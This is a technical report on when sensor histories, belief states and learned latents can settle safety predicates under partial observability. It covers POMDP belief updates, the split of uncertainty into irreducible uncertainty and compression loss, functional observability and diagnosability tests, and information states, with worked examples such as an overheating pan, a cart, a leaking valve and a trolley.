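# Safety predicates that belief states and learned latents cannot settle under partial observability

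## Hidden states, beliefs and safety predicates

A safety predicate is a condition that divides the possible states of a system into safe and unsafe ones, such as "the pan is not overheated" or "nobody is standing within the robot's reach". Engineers in robotics, control theory and artificial intelligence use these predicates to specify what a machine must never let happen, then try to prove, or at least measure, that it doesn't happen. Checking a predicate is trivial if the machine has access to the full state. But most machines rely on cameras, thermometers and logs, which show only part of the state, and with errors. This is called partial observability. Under partial observability, a machine that has stored every observation it ever made may still be able to calculate only the probability that the predicate is true.

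That probability can fall short of certainty for two reasons. The observations may never have contained the answer, or the software may have discarded it while compressing a long stream of sensor data into a short internal vector. The two cases can look identical from the outside, since the safety monitor can't separate safe from unsafe in either one. The first case needs a new sensor or a new way of using the old one, while the second needs better software.

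### The model and the belief

The standard mathematical model here is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward function, a transition function and an observation function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent, which chooses the actions, does not observe the state directly. It has only the history h, the full record of observations and actions so far.

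From the history one can compute the belief state b, which assigns to each hidden state its probability given h. There is no need to start from scratch at every step, because Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, which gives the probability of each state before the new observation is taken into account. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. A robot starts in one of the other three with equal probability and tries to move east. It moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, staying put if a wall blocks it. It then doesn't see the goal, which rules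 out the third cell, so the belief goes from (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333) to (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45).

The belief loses nothing that the history had to offer about the present state. Kaelbling and colleagues put it in terms of a sufficient statistic: once you have the correctly computed belief, no further data about the past would tell you more about where the system is now. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) states the same requirement as an equation, in which the probability of the state given the summary must equal its probability given the complete history. (That the belief also suffices for choosing actions is a separate result, which goes back to Åström in 1965.)

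### A pan on a hotplate

In a constructed example, a pan is either overheated or not, and its condition does not change. The prior probability that it is overheated is 0.1. The safety predicate φ is true if the pan is not overheated. Sensor A reads "hot" with probability 0.8 if the pan is overheated and 0.2 if it isn't, and its errors are independent from one reading to the next.

Suppose sensor A reads "hot" once. The overheated case contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the other case contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the belief that the pan is overheated becomes 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Working in odds is quicker. They start at 1 to 9, and each "hot" reading multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A second "hot" reading raises the belief to 0.64 and a third to 0.88. A "cold" reading divides the odds by 4, so a single one at the start would have lowered the belief to about 0.03.

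If we use sensor B instead, each reading multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5 = 1, because B reads "hot" half the time whether or not the pan is overheated. The belief stays at 0.1 even after a million readings.

Sensor A is similar to listening in the well-known tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. A tiger sits behind one of two doors, and listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100, and each act of listening gives a penalty of 1. In the long-run version, an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is does best to listen until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. It then opens the other door with a belief of about 0.97 that the door is safe, accepting a 3% chance of meeting the tiger because the expected benefit of more listening is smaller than the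 penalty. If listening is correct with probability only 0.65, the difference has to be five. A policy that maximises expected reward therefore accepts some doubt, and how much it accepts depends on the penalties.

### Determined and undetermined predicates

The belief support is the set of hidden states to which the belief gives positive probability. A predicate is *determined* when it has the same truth value in every state of the support. After three "hot" readings from sensor A, the support still contains both "overheated" and "not overheated", so φ is undetermined at a belief of 0.88, just as it was at 0.1.

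A history can determine a predicate without determining the state, as an example in LaValle's *Nondeterministic Information Spaces* (2020) shows. LaValle drops the probabilities and keeps only the set of states consistent with the history. Each action replaces the set with every state reachable from it, and each observation then removes the states that could not have produced it. In his example there are three states, 0, 1 and 2. The system starts in 0 or 2, an action with an uncertain effect expands the possibilities to all three, and an observation narrows them to {1, 2}. If state 0 is the only unsafe one, the system is now known to be safe, although nobody knows which state it is in. If state 2 is the unsafe one instead, the same history leaves safety undetermined, because the system could be in either state 1 or state 2.

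*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) counts a belief as one to avoid if its support contains any bad state, and counts the goal as reached only when the whole support lies inside the target set. A mixed support, one with both safe and unsafe states, is therefore treated as unsafe. A winning policy must reach bad states with probability zero and the target with probability one. Whether such a policy exists for a given belief depends only on the belief's support, not on how probable each state in it is, so by this standard the pan at 0.1 and the pan at 0.88 are the same case.

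"Determined" is a coarse notion, like the values "true", "false" and "unknown" that older planning systems assigned to propositions. Kaelbling and colleagues object that with only those values, a planner can't express that an agent is fairly sure of the combination to a lock and might as well try it. "Determined" suits a guarantee without exceptions but is too coarse for almost everything else, so the rest of the analysis needs a graded measure.

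Under both the coarse notion and the graded one, a belief can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) discusses when later measurements bring the belief of an observer who starts from the wrong prior together with the correct belief. If an observer thinks that only 1% of pans are overheated, when the true figure is 10%, three "hot" readings from sensor A raise the observer's probability to 0.39, where the correct value is 0.88. Further readings would continue to close the gap. With sensor B, the observer's probability stays at 0.01 however many readings arrive. Worse, an observer who gives overheating a prior of zero has a support containing only "not overheated". For that observer φ is determined and no reading can change this, even though 10% of pans are overheated. Kara and Yüksel's definitions exclude this last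 case by requiring the wrong prior to give positive probability to whatever the true one does.

### Latents and world models

Computing the exact belief requires the tables T and O, which nobody has for a robot that looks at a kitchen through a camera. Such systems learn a summary instead. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the general form, in which the agent has an internal state and a fixed function computes the next internal state from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation. The internal state is therefore a function of the history alone, z = σ(h), and Sinha and Mahajan call σ a history compression function. Throughout this report, z denotes the latent. Examples of latents include the last few camera frames, the activation vector of a recurrent neural network, and the belief itself.

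A world model is a learned model built around such a latent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses one for safe control. An encoder turns observations into a latent z, a dynamics model predicts the next z from the current z and the robot's action, and a classifier maps z to a score that should be negative when the state is unsafe. The classifier learns from examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe". In a physical experiment, the robot holds a pan full of wax over a hotplate.

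Kim and colleagues distinguish this setup from the textbook one. In a hand-written POMDP, "overheated" is on the list of states, so even with sensor B the belief explicitly assigns it a probability of 0.1. They call this a known unknown. A world model has to find its own variables in the data, and if the data never reflect temperature, the latent may contain nothing that corresponds to temperature, which would make it an unknown unknown.

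### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) gives the usual definition, H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the probabilities of a quantity's possible values. A predicate that is true with probability one half has an entropy of 1 bit, and a determined one has an entropy of 0. Before any reading, the entropy for the pan is 0.469 bits.

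The conditional entropy H(φ|h) is the average entropy of φ over all the histories that might occur, so a single reading can raise the entropy even though readings lower it on average. One "hot" reading from sensor A raises it from 0.469 to 0.890 bits, because a belief of 0.31 is closer to 0.5 than a belief of 0.1 is. A "cold" reading lowers it to 0.179 bits. "Hot" comes up 26% of the time and "cold" 74%, so the average is 0.26 × 0.890 + 0.74 × 0.179, or about 0.364 bits, which is below the original 0.469.

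Now let z be a latent. The conditional mutual information I(φ;h|z) is the amount that the history would still tell you about φ if you already had z. As *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) notes, it is just a difference of conditional entropies:

I(φ;h|z) = H(φ|z) − H(φ|h,z)

But z is a function of h. Anyone who has the history can compute the latent, so adding z to h adds nothing, and H(φ|h,z) = H(φ|h). Substitute and rearrange:

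**H(φ|z) = H(φ|h) + I(φ;h|z)**

On the left is the uncertainty about safety that remains for someone who has only the latent. The first term on the right is the *irreducible uncertainty*, which remains even with the whole history in hand. The second is the *compression loss*, the extra uncertainty that comes from keeping z and discarding the rest. Neither term can be negative. (The derivation also survives an encoder that adds random noise, provided the noise carries no information about φ beyond what is in h.)

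The pan gives these figures, all in bits:

| Readings | What the latent keeps | Irreducible uncertainty H(φ∣h) | Compression loss I(φ;h∣z) | Total H(φ∣z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from sensor A | The reading | 0.364 | 0 | 0.364 |
| One from sensor A | Nothing | 0.364 | 0.105 | 0.469 |
| Two from sensor A | "Hot" count minus "cold" count | 0.279 | 0 | 0.279 |
| Two from sensor A | Only the latest reading | 0.279 | 0.085 | 0.364 |
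| Any number from sensor B | Anything at all | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |

Compression is not harmful in itself. The latent that keeps only the difference between the two counts discards the order of the readings without losing any information about the pan, because the order was never evidence about it. A latent that keeps only the latest reading does lose information about the pan.

The latent alone cannot distinguish the two rows with a total of 0.469, because it gives a constant probability of 0.1 in both. In one row, the sensor was informative but the latent did not retain its reading. In the other, the sensor was uninformative. Telling them apart requires the history or an estimate of what it contained.

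The effect of degrading an observation can be measured in expected loss as well as in bits. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) compares the lowest expected loss achievable when estimating a target from an observation with the lowest achievable from a degraded version of that observation. The difference, called the excess minimum risk, is never negative for any loss function, but its size depends heavily on which one is used. Suppose the observation is one reading from sensor A and the loss counts wrong guesses about whether the pan is overheated. Without the reading, the best guess is always "not overheated", which is wrong 10% of the time. With the reading, the best guess is the same, because even a "hot" reading raises the belief that the pan is overheated only to 0.31. The excess minimum risk of discarding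 the reading is therefore zero under this loss function.

Suppose instead that the penalty is 10 for missing an overheated pan and 1 for a false alarm. Without the reading, the best policy is to always raise the alarm, which has an expected penalty of 0.9. With the reading, the best policy is to raise the alarm only on "hot", which lowers the expected penalty to 0.38. Losing 0.105 bits to compression can therefore be harmless or more than double the expected penalty, and plain accuracy is a poor way to tell which.

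A trained classifier can also do worse than its latent allows. With sensor B, the best possible output is a constant 0.1, which has an expected log loss of 0.469 bits. A classifier that outputs a constant 0.01 has an expected log loss of 0.677 bits. The difference is the classifier's own error, and more training on the same latents could remove it but could not reduce the expected loss below 0.469 bits.

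The same limit holds for the encoder. A larger network, more data or a better training objective can reduce the compression loss, at best to zero, but cannot reduce H(φ|h), because every latent is a function of the same history. Extra supervision has the same limit. Kim and colleagues trained a world model to reconstruct thermal images from ordinary camera input, and remark that this does not fundamentally add information to that input. Lowering H(φ|h) requires a different history, obtained through another sensor, more readings from an informative sensor, or an action that reveals the hidden condition. For the pan with sensor B, the best possible encoder does only as well as one that always outputs zero.

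## When observations can settle a safety predicate

A history determines φ if φ has the same value in every hidden state consistent with that history. Observations are therefore guaranteed to settle φ exactly when φ has the same value in any two hidden states consistent with the same history.

As LaValle's three-state example showed, settling φ requires less than recovering the whole state. But recovering most of the state may not be enough. A history can reveal 99 of 100 variables and still leave safety undetermined if φ depends on the remaining one.

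### Linear systems

In a linear system, each variable at the next step is a weighted sum of the current variables, and so is each sensor reading, so the requirement becomes a matrix calculation. The dynamics are x(t+1) = Ax(t), the readings are y(t) = Cx(t), and the target, the quantity that safety depends on, is Fx. With n variables, the first n readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), …, CAⁿ⁻¹x(0). Stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix O (unrelated to the observation function of a POMDP, also written O), so these readings together equal Ox(0). Later readings add no information about x(0), because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are weighted sums of the lower ones.

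Two starting states that differ by a vector d produce identical readings exactly when Od = 0, and their targets differ by Fd. The target is therefore recoverable if and only if Fd = 0 whenever Od = 0. That holds exactly when every row of F is a weighted sum of rows of O, so that placing F underneath O doesn't increase the number of independent rows:

**rank[O; F] = rank O**

*Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) gives this as the necessary and sufficient condition for *functional observability*, which means that the inputs and readings over a finite time uniquely determine the target. When the condition holds, there is a matrix G with F = GO, and multiplying the readings by G gives the target. Control inputs don't affect the test, because anyone who knows them can calculate their contribution to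 each reading and subtract it.

In the systems below, the sensor reads only the first variable, C = [1 0], and the target is the second variable, F = [0 1]. The third system has an extra variable, so C and F each gain a zero.

| System | Rows of O | rank O | rank[O; F] | Target recoverable? | Whole state recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0], [1 0] | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| A = [1 0.1; 0 1] | [1 0], [1 0.1] | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
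| The same, plus a third variable that affects nothing | [1 0 0], [1 0.1 0], [1 0.2 0] | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |

When A is the identity, the second variable never influences the first, so the readings don't depend on it. The entry 0.1 adds that influence, making the two variables the position and velocity of a cart, with readings 0.1 seconds apart. Positions of 3.0 and 3.2 give a velocity of (3.2 − 3.0)/0.1 = 2. The third variable could be the temperature of the cart's cargo. The positions don't determine it, so the state is unobservable, but we can still check a speed limit. If the limit were on the cargo's temperature, F would be [0 0 1] and the rank would rise from 2 to 3.

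A safety predicate is often a threshold on a quantity, and observations can settle whether the threshold is met without determining the quantity itself. Suppose a lift with a limit of 10 tonnes carries two crates. A scale weighs the first crate, and the second is known to weigh at most 2 tonnes. The total weight cannot be recovered because F = [1 1] raises the rank from 1 to 2. But if the scale reads 3, the total is between 3 and 5 tonnes and the lift is safe. If it reads 11, the lift is overloaded whatever the second crate weighs. Only readings between 8 and 10 leave φ undetermined. These conclusions depend on knowing bounds on the second crate's weight in advance. Without any such bounds, a target that fails the rank test could have any value, so no reading would settle a threshold on it.

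### How fragile the answer can be

Whether observations can settle a safety predicate can depend on a single coefficient. Montanari, Duan and Motter describe a system of five variables with a sensor on x₅. The variables x₂, x₃ and x₄ all affect x₅ with equal strength, and x₃ and x₄ never change. The full state is unobservable because the readings can't distinguish x₃ from x₄. The target, x₂, can still be recovered because it influences its own rate of change, which gives it a distinctive effect on later readings. If that self-influence were zero, x₂ could not be recovered, because adding one unit to x₂ and subtracting one from x₃ would leave every reading unchanged.

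Engineers often know which variables influence which, but not how strongly. For this case, Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, replace the rank test with two conditions on the network of influences. Every target must have a path to some sensor, and no target may belong to a minimal *dilation*, which here is a group of variables that acts on fewer variables than it contains. Without its self-influence, x₂ forms such a group with x₃, since both act only on x₅. If both conditions hold, the targets are recoverable for almost all values of the coefficients.

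Estimating only the target variables can require far fewer sensors. In the metabolic networks studied, recovering the whole state requires monitoring 8–16% of all metabolites, but if the targets are 1% of the metabolites, sensors on 0.17–0.24% of the variables are enough.

A recoverable quantity may still be recovered inaccurately. The cart's velocity is ten times the difference between two positions, so if each position can be off by 0.01, the velocity can be off by 0.2. Montanari, Freitas and colleagues, in *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems*, measure this amplification of noise and extend the rank test to nonlinear systems. They replace the rows of O with the reading and its successive time derivatives, each written as a function of the state. The target is recoverable near a given state if, throughout a neighbourhood of that state, the target's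 gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those functions. Their theorem establishes only that this condition is sufficient. The condition is also local, and checking it requires smooth, known equations.

One test used the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, with a sensor on x₁. The rate of change of x₁ is ẋ₁ = σ(x₂ − x₁), where σ is a known constant, so x₂ can always be calculated as x₁ + ẋ₁/σ. Solving for x₃ requires dividing by x₁, which is impossible when x₁ = 0 and amplifies noise when x₁ is close to 0. In simulations with slightly noisy readings, the error in the whole state grew sharply whenever x₁ approached 0, while the error in x₂ remained bounded. In a model of a neuron, estimates from noisy readings of one fast variable had a root-mean-square error of 0.0242 for the membrane potential and 0.4006 for a slow current.

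Montanari and colleagues' last example, a model of epileptic seizures, is closer to a safety monitor. A slow hidden variable determines how close the brain is to a seizure, and the only reading is a simulated brain-wave signal. Reconstructing the slow variable is about 100 times more sensitive to noise in the normal state than during a seizure, but a warning is only useful in the normal state. They therefore use the loss of observability itself as the warning sign.

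### Testing from past records

All of these tests need a model of the system. In *Data-driven functional state estimation of complex networks* (December 2025), Zhang, Luo and colleagues proposed a test that uses past records instead. They arrange old inputs and readings in a Hankel matrix, where each column is a short window of the record that starts one step later than the previous column. Then they add an extra row containing the target's value at the start of each window. The target is functionally observable if and only if this row does not increase the matrix's rank.

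The result holds for linear systems whose coefficients don't change over time. It also requires past measurements of the target, perhaps from an expensive sensor that is unavailable in daily operation. Zhang and colleagues point out that inputs and readings alone aren't enough to estimate the target, because the internal variables could be redefined in any invertible way without changing the inputs or readings.

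The last requirement is that the inputs vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. Suppose the system whose A is the identity receives no input, and the sensor reads 3 and the target is 2 at every step. The row of 2s is two thirds of the row of 3s, so adding it doesn't raise the rank, and the target wrongly appears recoverable. The two values only happened to go together in this record, and inputs that moved the two variables independently would show that.

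Noise tends to cause the opposite mistake by making rows independent that would otherwise be weighted sums of each other. Zhang and colleagues reduce this by estimating how much of the record is signal and discarding the rest. They tested the method in simulations of a water network with 97 nodes, a power grid with 39 nodes and a nonlinear network of 50 neurons. In the water network, four estimators tracked the same target, each using a different sensor. When they added a random offset to one sensor for 30 seconds, only the estimator that used it went wrong, which identified the faulty sensor. For the neurons, they approximated the system by a linear one with additional variables. Estimates improved with up to 100 added functions but got worse with 200, possibly because of overfitting.

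### Faults in discrete systems

For systems with discrete states and events, the counterpart of functional observability is *diagnosability*, which Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced in 1995. Some events appear in the system's log, while others, including many faults, don't. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) defines a system as diagnosable if any fault becomes certain within a finite number of steps after it occurs, meaning that every sequence of events that fits the log contains a fault.

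A valve opens and closes in a regular cycle and may silently develop a leak. The system is diagnosable if a leaking valve always triggers a pressure alarm within three cycles and a sound valve never does. It is not diagnosable if a leaking valve can produce the same log as a sound one forever, even if this is very unlikely. For example, if each cycle after the leak triggers the alarm with probability 0.1, the chance of 50 cycles without an alarm is only about 0.5%, but no number of cycles guarantees an alarm.

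For safety, the length of the delay matters as much as whether it is finite. If a leaking valve can flood the room in two cycles, confirming the leak after three is too late. *Observability and diagnosability of finite state systems* (De Santis and Di Benedetto, 2016) defines diagnosability relative to any chosen critical set of states, and its conditions give an estimate of the detection delay. This definition also concerns whether the system has been in a critical state at some point in the past. If the valve can reseal itself, knowing that it once leaked does not settle whether it is leaking now.

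Predicting a fault is harder than detecting one. A perfect predictor must raise an alarm before every fault, and only when a fault is inevitable. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) distinguishes boundary states, from which a fault may occur in the next step, from indicator states, from which a fault is sure to occur within a finite number of steps. A future fault is certain only if every state that fits the log is an indicator state. For example, a worn cable that may snap at any moment or hold for years is easy to detect once it snaps, but no log can justify a certain prediction that it will.

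The valve and the cable illustrate two problems that need different remedies. The valve has an *estimation gap*, meaning that nobody can tell from the observations whether the constraint is violated now, because the leak never shows in the log. The cable has a *prediction gap*, meaning that a violation is visible once it occurs, but nobody can reliably predict it from the observations. Better sensors may close an estimation gap but may not close a prediction gap, because even complete knowledge of the cable's present state might not be enough to predict its future.

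### At once, eventually, or never

Some observations settle a predicate sooner than others. A speedometer with no error immediately settles whether a vehicle is within the speed limit, while exact position readings take two steps. With the valve that always triggers an alarm, it takes at most three cycles to settle whether there is a leak.

Noisy readings may settle φ only in the limit. Sensor A is right 80% of the time, so 20 readings of an overheated pan will on average include 16 "hot" and 4 "cold". That result raises the odds that the pan is overheated from 1:9 to about 1.9 million to 1. The belief support still contains both conditions after any finite number of readings, and H(φ|h) approaches zero without reaching it. Sensor A can therefore never provide a guarantee without exceptions, but it can soon provide one with a tiny error probability. Even this depends on the pan's condition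 staying the same. If the pan can heat up or cool down between readings, old readings become less useful and some uncertainty may remain permanently. Sensor B is uninformative, so its readings never settle φ.

An estimate can also converge on a target that fails the rank test. Suppose the hidden second variable halves at every step and still has no effect on the sensor. The sensor readings can't reveal its starting value, but the guess "zero" becomes more and more accurate. Zhang and colleagues build on the same idea to design estimators whose error goes to zero over time whatever the initial guess. If the hidden variable starts between 0 and 8 and safety requires it to be at most 1, φ is sure to be true after three steps, because the dynamics alone bring every possible value into the safe range.

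### Actions that reveal the hidden state

In a linear system, the choice of action doesn't affect which states one can tell apart, because the effect of a known action can be subtracted from the readings. Elsewhere it can make all the difference. Imagine a machine with a hidden flywheel and a visible wheel. With the clutch disengaged, the visible wheel stands still, and A is the identity. Engaging the clutch makes the visible wheel turn at the flywheel's speed, which puts the entry 0.1 into A, and two readings are then enough to find the speed. The sensor is the same as before. (Some theoretical work avoids the issue by studying revealing POMDPs, where the model itself guarantees that the state becomes known again and again.)

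*Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) argues that engineers should design the controller and the diagnostic system together, because the controller's design can significantly affect whether faults are diagnosable. For example, if the valve's leak shows up only in a pressure test, the system is not diagnosable when the controller can postpone the test indefinitely, but it becomes diagnosable when the controller must run the test every ten cycles.

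But the revealing action may be dangerous. Suppose that engaging the clutch wrecks the gearbox if the flywheel is turning too fast, and the predicate is whether the flywheel is turning too fast. Engaging the clutch would settle the predicate, but it is safe only if the flywheel is not turning too fast. The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues has the same structure, since opening a door reveals at once where the tiger is. In that problem, the agent can listen first, which is safe but unreliable.

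Whether the agent may engage the clutch depends on the safety standard. Junges and colleagues require bad states to have probability zero, so the agent may not engage it as long as excessive speed is in the belief support, however improbable it is. Under a standard of expected cost, it may. If a wrecked gearbox costs 100 and waiting for the flywheel to slow down costs 5, engaging the clutch is better once the probability of excessive speed is below 5%. But waiting makes the predicate true even if nobody learns the initial speed, as with the variable that halves at every step.

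If the flywheel never slows down and there is no safe test, an agent under the probability-zero standard never learns whether φ holds, even though a prohibited action would reveal it. An analysis that allows every action therefore overstates what a safe agent can learn. It should instead check whether φ is constant on each set of states that remains possible after the actions the agent is permitted to take.

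### A ceiling on every policy

Even where φ remains uncertain, one can ask how well the best possible policy would do with a given sensor. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a ceiling on expected reward that holds for every policy, no matter how large the neural network behind it or how it was trained. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a single decision, the ceiling depends on two numbers: R, the best expected reward available without looking at the sensor, and I, the mutual information between the reading and the hidden state. The ceiling is the largest p for which

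p log₂(p/R) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − R)) ≤ I

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the difference between the distributions of a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that does so with probability R. The inequality comes from comparing the real sensor with a dummy whose readings are unrelated to the state, so that no policy using it can earn more than R. The real sensor differs from the dummy by I bits. Turning readings into actions cannot increase this difference, so these I bits limit how far the reward can rise above R.

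In the pan example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the pan is overheated. Always answering "not overheated" gives R = 0.9. For sensor B, I = 0 and the ceiling is 0.9, so every policy is wrong at least 10% of the time. For one reading from sensor A, I = 0.105 bits and the ceiling is about 0.99, but the best policy achieves only 0.9 because a single reading never changes the best guess. The ceiling is valid but much too loose here. It would be exact if half of all pans were overheated, since it would then be 0.8, which an agent achieves by trusting sensor A.

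Majumdar and colleagues allow other measures of difference in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the choice affects how tight the ceiling is. For the pan with the original prior, using the total variation distance lowers the ceiling from 0.99 to 0.96. They also extend the method to sequences of decisions by working backwards from the last one. They test it on a standard POMDP in which a robot must avoid lava, a robot catching a falling object, and obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor. In each test, they compare the ceiling with the reward of an actual policy, so the best achievable performance must lie between the two.

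A low ceiling proves that a sensor is inadequate, but a high one doesn't prove that it is adequate, partly because the quantity I includes all information about the state, relevant or not. If sensor A also reported the pan's colour, that would increase I and raise the ceiling, even if colour had nothing to do with heat. For a single decision whose reward depends only on φ, the solution is to include only information about φ, though with camera images this too has to be estimated from samples.

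The method can also compare sensors. If a policy using one sensor scores higher than the ceiling for another, the first sensor is provably better for that task. Majumdar and colleagues mention the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone, as Tesla prefers, or need the wider range of sensors that Waymo uses. A ceiling for the camera-only car would give a minimum collision rate that no software improvement could get below.

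## What a summary of the history preserves

An agent that has run for a week can't plan from every reading it has received, so it keeps a summary and discards the readings. Whether the summary still gives the right probability for φ depends on what its designers built it to predict.

### The belief is enough for control

Åström showed in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) that a controller that doesn't see the state can plan as if the belief were a fully observed state. This works because planning needs only the expected cost of each action and the probability of each possible next belief, and the current belief determines both. The expected cost is the action's average cost over the hidden states, weighted by b(s). The denominator in Bayes' rule, Pr(o | a, b), is the probability of observing o next, and the rule then gives the new belief that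 follows from o.

*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) showed that, with finitely many decisions left, the best expected payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief (the probabilities of the hidden states). If a plan fixes an action for every possible sequence of future observations, its expected payoff is an average over hidden states, so it is linear in the belief. There are finitely many such plans, and the best payoff at any belief is the highest value among their linear functions.

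In the pan example, missing an overheated pan has a penalty of 10 and a false alarm has a penalty of 1. If p is the probability of overheating, the expected penalty is 10p for staying silent and 1 − p for raising the alarm. These are equal at p = 1/11, or about 0.09, so this decision depends only on whether p is above or below that threshold. The controller would raise the alarm whether p was 0.31 or 0.88, so a summary can be good enough for choosing an action while discarding most of the belief.

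### Two conditions on a summary

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, work out what a summary needs to keep. They treat the system as a black box: actions and random disturbances go in, and observations and rewards come out. A summary z = σ(h) is an *information state* if it meets two conditions, where R is the reward for the current step and z′ is the next summary:

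P1: E[R | h, a] = E[R | z, a]

P2: Pr(z′ | h, a) = Pr(z′ | z, a)

Under P1, someone who has only the summary can calculate the expected reward of each action as well as someone who has the full history. Under P2, the same is true of the probabilities for the next summary.

Any summary with both properties supports exact planning, which we can prove by working backwards from the last step. In that step only the expected reward matters, and P1 makes it the same given z as given h. One step earlier, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next summary, and P2 makes that expected value the same given z as given h. Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that an agent with only z loses no expected reward.

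P2 can be hard to check directly, so Subramanian and colleagues also give a stronger pair of conditions:

P2a: z′ = f(z, o, a) for some fixed function f

P2b: Pr(o | h, a) = Pr(o | z, a)

P2a means that the agent can update the summary without going back to the history, and P2b means that the summary predicts the next observation as well as the history does. Together they imply P2:

Pr(z′ | h, a) = Σₒ 1[f(z, o, a) = z′] · Pr(o | h, a)

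 = Σₒ 1[f(z, o, a) = z′] · Pr(o | z, a)

 = Pr(z′ | z, a)

The bracket equals 1 if observation o would turn z into z′ and 0 otherwise. By P2a, the probability of reaching z′ is the total probability of the observations that lead there, which gives the first line. P2b then allows h to be replaced by z. The last line applies P2a again, with only z known.

The belief meets P1, P2a and P2b, so Åström's result is a special case. But a summary can satisfy P2 without satisfying P2b. For example, an agent might see both a cart and a television showing static, while its reward depends only on the cart's position. The position is an information state because it predicts the reward and its own next value, but it can't predict the next frame of static.

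An information state can be very small. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, a machine wears out in stages, and its operator can see its condition only by stopping it for an inspection. The condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an information state, however long the maintenance record is.

### Safety as a cost

A black box with observations and rewards as its only outputs has no place for a predicate on hidden states. To bring φ in, charge a cost of 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The expected value of such a cost is the probability that the state is unsafe, so P1 becomes

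Pr(unsafe | h, a) = Pr(unsafe | z, a)

The summary now preserves the probability of danger but not the truth of φ, which even the full history may not determine. Suppose the machine breaks with probability 0.02 in each step and stays broken. Ten steps after an inspection found it sound, the probability that it is broken is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, whether we calculate it from the pair ("sound", 10) or from the full maintenance record. If the cost applies to the present state, P1 holds exactly when the compression loss is zero.

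The safety cost has to satisfy P1 separately from the task reward. Suppose that after one history the task reward is 10 and the state is unsafe with probability 0.1, while after another the task reward is 0 and the state is certainly safe. If an engineer subtracts a penalty of 100 for unsafe states, the expected combined reward is 0 after both histories. P1 for the combined reward then allows the summary to merge them, although only the first carries any risk.

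### Summaries built for the task

If the reward ignores safety, an information state may discard facts that the history fully determines. Subramanian and colleagues discuss systems with mirror symmetry, such as a trolley on a track from −B to B. If the dynamics are symmetric and the reward depends only on the distance from the centre, the absolute value |s| is an information state.

Now suppose that the left end of the track overhangs a stairwell and the right end doesn't. The trolley's sensors show its exact position, so the history determines φ. But |s| doesn't distinguish left from right, so near the ends it leaves one bit of uncertainty about φ if both sides are equally likely. All of that uncertainty is compression loss, and none of it is irreducible. The summary still preserves everything relevant to the reward, so the trolley's task performance wouldn't reveal the problem, which would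 appear only when somebody attached a safety monitor to the summary.

Some authors, as Subramanian and colleagues discuss, also require an information state to satisfy Pr(s | h) = Pr(s | z), so that the summary preserves the probability of every hidden state. It then also preserves the probability of every predicate about the present state, including any defined later. But this requirement rules out |s| and many other compact summaries, and a learner that doesn't know the hidden states can't check whether a summary meets it.

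For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the mean of the belief is an information state. The probability that a temperature exceeds a limit also depends on the belief's spread, but in these systems the spread is the same after every history of a given length, so anyone who knows the model and the time can compute it. If the sensor's noise depended on the hidden state, histories with the same mean could have different spreads, and a summary that kept only the mean would lose that difference.

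### Summaries built to predict observations

One could also design the summary to predict only what the sensors will show, ignoring rewards. A *predictive state representation*, or PSR, describes the present by the probabilities of future observations under each possible course of action. One can build it from recorded observations and actions, without listing any hidden states. As Subramanian and colleagues note, a PSR is sufficient to predict future observations but not necessarily rewards. A safety cost is a reward with the sign changed, so a PSR may not be sufficient to predict it either.

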